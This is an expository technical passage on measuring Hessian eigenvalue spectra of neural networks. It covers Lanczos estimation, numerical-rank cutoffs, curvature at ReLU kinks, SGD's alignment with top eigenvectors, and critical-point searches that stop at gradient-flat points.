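The learning coefficient is a single number for the degeneracy around a trained network. Finding individual eigenvalues requires second derivatives, and the full Hessian is too large to store except for small networks. Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network has 410,880 weights, so its Hessian would fill about 675 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. They computed only its 5,000 leading eigenvectors.

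### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The product Hv of the Hessian and a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Automatic differentiation computes it exactly in the time it takes to compute a few gradients. It computes ∇L·v, then differentiates it with respect to the weights. Computing the whole matrix this way takes one product per weight, so it is practical only for very small networks.

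A cheaper route to program is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

Hv ≈ (∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)) / (2ε).

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses this formula for language models whose weights are spread over many GPUs, because it needs only two ordinary gradient computations. The step ε must balance the error from ignoring higher derivatives, which grows as ε², against the rounding error, which grows as 1/ε. With 32-bit numbers, the best step is between 0.001 and 0.01, and the error is around 10⁻⁵. With the 16-bit numbers common in language-model training, the best step is about 0.1, and the error is around 10⁻².

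Errors of this size can affect the measured rank. At a = b = 1, the two-weight loss with t = 1 has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Along the valley floor, the formula gives ε²/2 instead of 0, which is 0.005 for a step of ε = 0.1. We therefore cannot use a finite-difference product to establish that an eigenvalue is exactly zero.

### From products to a spectrum

The simplest way to find the largest eigenvalue is to multiply a random vector by H again and again, because the component along the most curved direction grows fastest. The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products:

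1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length 1 and compute Hq₁.
2. Subtract the parts of the result that lie along the earlier vectors, and scale the remainder to length 1. This gives q₂. Repeat until there are m vectors.
3. Put the numbers qᵢᵀHqⱼ into an m × m matrix T, which has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and directly beside it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of T. The outermost ones approximate the outermost eigenvalues of H.

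The same matrix gives an estimate of the whole spectrum of H. A random unit vector has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along each of the n eigenvectors of H. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of T therefore estimates the share of H's eigenvalues near the corresponding eigenvalue of T. *WinQ* (2026), which uses the method on language models, averages over several random starts and smooths the resulting spikes into a curve.

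In the linear network with 460 weights, for example, the Hessian at a balanced solution for a rank-1 target of size 1, with whitened inputs, has the eigenvalue 2 once, 1 twenty-one times and 0 the other 438 times. Three Lanczos steps recover these three values exactly, and the quadrature weight on 0 averages 438/460 over random starting vectors. One starting vector estimates the dimension of the kernel with a standard deviation of about 6.

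Real spectra have far more distinct values, and rounding errors limit the number of steps. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the parts along the last two vectors keeps each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With rounding errors, the vectors stop being perpendicular, and the algorithm finds extra copies of the same large eigenvalue, called ghost eigenvalues. The version in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) subtracts the parts along all earlier vectors at each step, which requires storing them all. *HessFormer* (2025), which measured the spectrum of a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, could not go beyond ten steps because of ghost eigenvalues. Ten steps represent the 70 billion eigenvalues by ten points per random start, so they can show a large concentration near zero but not how many eigenvalues are exactly zero.

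### Counting eigenvalues that are small but not zero

The numerical rank of a Hessian is the number of eigenvalues whose size exceeds a chosen cutoff. An absolute cutoff is arbitrary because rescaling the loss multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor without changing the shape of the landscape. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) therefore counts an eigenvalue as meaningfully negative only if its size exceeds 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue.

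A relative cutoff does not depend on units, but the researcher must still choose its value. For example, with two ReLU target vectors 10° apart in ten dimensions, the Hessian at the solution has an exact rank of 20, and its largest eigenvalue is almost exactly 1.

| Cutoff, as a share of the largest eigenvalue | Numerical rank |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 19 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 10 |

The last row is the rank that the Hessian would have if the two targets were identical.

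A relative cutoff can also discard curvature when the largest eigenvalue grows. With k perpendicular ReLU targets, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue stays at 0.09 while the largest grows in proportion to k. At k = 400, the largest is about 1,100 times the smallest, so a cutoff of 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue treats half of the 160,000 eigenvalues as zero, even though the Hessian has full rank.

The data sample affects the result too. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that when the sample shrank from 1% of the training data to 0.1% and then 0.01%, both the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative curvature grew. A small sample also limits the rank of the Gauss-Newton part, which cannot exceed the number of target values in the sample. Numerical ranks are comparable only when measured with the same cutoff, sample and precision.

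### The curvature at ReLU kinks

For ReLU networks, exact Hessian-vector products can converge to the wrong value as the number of samples grows. Arjevani gives the example of the mean of max(0, X − w) over a standard normal X. Automatic differentiation returns a second derivative of 0 however many samples it averages. The true second derivative is the normal density at w, because the first derivative is minus the probability that X exceeds w.

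Finite differences can recover the missing curvature. In this example, the formula divides the fraction of samples between w − ε and w + ε by 2ε, which gives a histogram estimate of the density. At w = 0 with 10,000 samples, a step of ε = 0.1 gives 0.40 with a standard error of 0.014. A step of 0.001 raises the standard error to 0.14, and a step too small to cross any sample gives 0 again.

Automatic differentiation gives the correct Hessian for the training loss, since the kinks add no curvature to that loss at almost every setting of the weights. The result can be wrong, even in sign, for the expected loss or for the curvature along a gradient descent step that crosses many kinks. For one ReLU student and one target v, with the output weight fixed, the averaged sample Hessian tends to half the identity matrix at every w. But if w is perpendicular to v and half as long, the smallest eigenvalue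 of the expected loss's Hessian is ½ − 2/π, or about −0.14.

How much this affects published measurements depends on the prediction errors. The spectrum of the Gauss-Newton part is unaffected because it uses only first derivatives, which remain correct after averaging. Hessians at exact solutions, including Kühn and Rosenow's teacher-student spectra, are also unaffected because the residual part is zero there, as are Hessians of linear networks, which have no kinks. Safran and Shamir's eigenvalues at bad minima come from formulas for the expected loss, which already contain the missing term.

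Curvature measurements are doubtful for ReLU networks that do not fit their data exactly. These include Milne's curvature along training paths and the CIFAR-10 spectrum of Kühn and Rosenow, if one reads them as describing the expected loss. Negative eigenvalues are the most prone to error, because they can come only from the residual part of the Hessian. Large positive eigenvalues come mostly from the Gauss-Newton part and should change less. Arjevani calculates the kink terms separately and checks them with finite differences.

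### The bulk and the outliers

LeCun and colleagues (1998) and Dauphin and colleagues (2014) had already studied Hessian eigenvalues in small networks. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed exact spectra before and after training. Their smallest network for handwritten digits had two hidden ReLU units and 1,600 weights. After training on 1,000 images, most of its eigenvalues lay in a bulk around zero, and a few large ones lay outside it. Widening the network added eigenvalues only to the bulk.

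A repeat of the experiment used two round clouds of points and networks with 18 to 434 parameters. Each network's Hessian had two isolated eigenvalues, with either cross-entropy or squared error. Spreading out each cloud so that the clouds overlapped more made these eigenvalues grow. Training ended with a small but nonzero gradient and some slightly negative eigenvalues, so the endpoints were not exactly minima.

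Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, varied the data and the network separately. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to classify 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters in 100 dimensions. In every case, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap in the Hessian's spectrum equalled the number of clusters. On 1,000 digit images, widening the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units left the largest eigenvalues almost unchanged. The proportion of negative eigenvalues also stayed the same, and the negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the largest ones.

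Their explanation uses the Gauss-Newton part, which is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per example. If the examples of a class have similar gradients, their matrices are nearly the same, and k classes produce about k large eigenvalues. This explanation works for well-separated classes but not in general. Arjevani points to regression problems with a single output, where the number of large eigenvalues grows with the input dimension d. For example, the teacher-student problem with perpendicular targets has d + 1 large eigenvalues.

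The large number of Hessian eigenvalues near zero led Sagun and colleagues to doubt that solutions occupy separate basins. They trained a plain AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 images, then continued from the endpoint with batches of 32. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point. In a similar experiment on digits, the outlying eigenvalues were smaller with small batches. But the loss had no barrier along the straight line between the two AlexNet solutions.

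All the spectra in these two papers came from small networks. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) objected that these networks had only thousands of parameters, while image classifiers of the time had tens of millions. Granziol and Juarev have since estimated spectra for language models with up to 100 billion weights. On a 32-billion-weight model, one Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds for *HessFormer*.

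Granziol and Juarev also tested a common shortcut, which keeps the second derivatives within each layer and drops the mixed derivatives between layers. In mid-sized language models, the error was about as large as the Hessian, and the products pointed in the wrong directions. The two-weight loss suggests how the shortcut can distort the rank. At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 1, so its rank is 1. Dropping the mixed derivatives leaves the identity matrix, which has rank 2 and no longer shows the flat direction along the valley. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds another substitute that takes little computation, using a single gradient and the network's symmetries. The paper uses a version with no negative eigenvalues, which suits an optimizer but cannot reveal a saddle.

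### Does training need only the most curved directions?

If only a few directions have much curvature, training might take place mainly in them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) proposed this in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, after measuring how much of the gradient lies in the space spanned by the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used small batches for training but computed the gradient and the Hessian on the full training set. The share of the gradient's squared length in this space started low and rose close to 1 early in training.

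To cover more cases, they used a measure that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg. A random vector in the top space would score about 0.87, and a random vector in the whole weight space would score close to 0. The averages ranged from 0.86 for random labels to 0.99 for a regression task. A network with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, scored 0.96, so the ReLU's kinks are not the cause of the high cosines.

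Much of the top space also stayed in place from about step 100 to the end of the measured period, while the space of the next ten eigenvectors turned quickly. With ten classes, the stable part had nine dimensions, matching the C − 1 in the rank formulas for cross-entropy. Gur-Ari and colleagues reasoned that a small gradient step lowers the loss in proportion to the gradient's squared length, so if nearly all of that length lies in the top space, a step confined to the top space should lower the loss almost as much.

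Song, Ahn and Yun tested this prediction directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from a sentiment dataset. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and tracked a running average of the fraction of the gradient's length in the top space. Once this average passed 0.95, they switched to one of two modified methods. Dom-SGD kept only the part of each update in the top space, and Bulk-SGD kept only the rest. Both recomputed the top eigenvectors at every step.

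Under Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update. The switch to these methods came when the convolutional network's training accuracy was around 53%, so these results were not an effect of the last stage of training.

Noise from small batches kept the gradient in the top space. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the gradient left that space almost immediately, and it returned when they switched back. The two methods nevertheless followed nearly the same path. Song and colleagues explain this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²), the average of two sample losses that differ from it by ±100xy. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so its x component is more than 99.8% of its length. But most of the remaining loss comes from y, which contributes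 0.125, while x contributes 0.05.

A step of size 10⁻⁴ from this point shrinks x by 10%, but the noise adds or subtracts 0.005, and the expected loss rises by 0.003 in the x direction. In the y direction, the expected loss falls by 0.000025. This decrease is much smaller, but it accumulates over many steps, while x only jitters around the valley floor. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove for quadratic losses that when the eigenvalues are far enough apart, there is always a range of step sizes at which the high-curvature part of a step raises the expected loss and the low-curvature part lowers it.

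The quadratic model does not fully explain the success of Bulk-SGD. In the example, the loss cannot fall below 0.05 if x never changes. In a network, the top eigenvectors rotate as the weights move, so the directions that Bulk-SGD leaves untrained also change.

With large steps, full-batch gradient descent oscillates across the steepest directions, and the gradient aligns with them even without noise. Keeping only the part of each update in this top space again stopped progress, and the same happened with momentum and Adam. Song and colleagues found that momentum and Adam greatly increase the effective step size outside the top space, which may partly explain why they train faster. Similarly, *BSFA* (2025) reports that after 4,000 steps, rescaling the updates in the top space barely changed training speed, but rescaling the rest changed it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions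 in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same split when several machines train separately and periodically average their weights.

The steep directions still matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained with Bulk-SGD from the start often matched SGD's test accuracy, but at larger step sizes the loss frequently diverged early in training. Song and colleagues also observed that the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows faster under Bulk-SGD.

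None of this shows that training takes place in the kernel. The gradient has no component along a direction that comes from an exact symmetry, so training makes no progress there. In the quadratic model, the useful direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and the steep direction has an eigenvalue of 1,000. A cutoff at 0.1% of the larger eigenvalue would put the useful direction on the border of the numerical kernel, even though all the lasting progress happens along it.

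The tests also don't rule out training in some other small space. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) classifies directions by how much a small change to the starting weights along them grows or shrinks over a whole training run. Training confined to about 300 directions in which changes shrink, or about 1,000 in which they grow, worked nearly as well as ordinary training. Training in the remaining directions, which the paper also calls the bulk, was ineffective with fewer than about 4,000 of them. These spaces stay fixed during training and describe the whole run, while the top Hessian space describes the curvature at one moment.

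### Searches that stop in the kernel

A large kernel also complicates the search for critical points. Numerical searches supported the idea that large networks have no bad minima. Dauphin and colleagues in 2014, and Pennington and Bahri in 2017, reported that points with a high loss had many negative Hessian eigenvalues, and only points with a low loss had few. This would mean that gradient descent can get stuck only where the loss is already low.

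Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) found in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* that searches for critical points often stop where the gradient is not zero. One search method minimizes |∇L|²/2, whose gradient is H∇L, where H is the Hessian of the loss L. Another, Newton's method, uses H to predict where the gradient will be zero. Neither method takes a step when H∇L = 0. If H has a nontrivial kernel, H∇L can be zero while ∇L is not, and the paper calls such a point a strict gradient-flat point. Along the gradient direction there, the loss has a slope but no curvature.

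Their two-variable example is

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The function's only critical point is the minimum at (−3, 0). At (√2, 0), the second derivative in x is zero and the slope is about 3.3. Newton's method with safeguards converged to this point from many starting points. Gradient descent instead follows the slope down to the minimum.

Frye and colleagues first tested the critical-point search on a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, and it found them. When they added Swish, a smooth activation function, to the same architecture and kept the same data, no run showed the sudden speed-up typical of Newton's method near a critical point. They then ran 100 searches on a small network with two hidden layers, trained to reproduce tiny digit images.

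| Outcome after 500 iterations | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| likely critical point (squared gradient length below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
| gradient almost entirely in the kernel, but not a critical point | 28% |
| neither | 58% |

In 99 of the 100 runs, the search passed through at least one point where half or more of the gradient lay in the Hessian's kernel, by the paper's measure. One run stopped at a gradient-flat point with a squared gradient norm of 2 × 10⁻⁵, lower than any value seen in ordinary training of the same network. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence of a nearby critical point.

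The most gradient-flat points from each run reproduced the earlier relationship between loss and negative eigenvalues. The likely critical points did not; their loss equalled that of a network with all weights zero, and only a few of their eigenvalues were negative. Frye and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies also collected mostly gradient-flat points. Pennington and Bahri accepted points with squared gradient lengths below 10⁻⁶, a cutoff in the middle of the range where Frye and colleagues found points that were not critical. Dauphin and colleagues gave no cutoff.

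This removes much of the numerical support for the claim that networks have no bad minima, but it is not evidence against the weaker claim that training usually avoids them. The stronger claim is false for a separate reason: proofs show that both ReLU and smooth networks can have bad minima. Frye and colleagues also found one in an over-parameterized classifier trained on 50 images with random labels.
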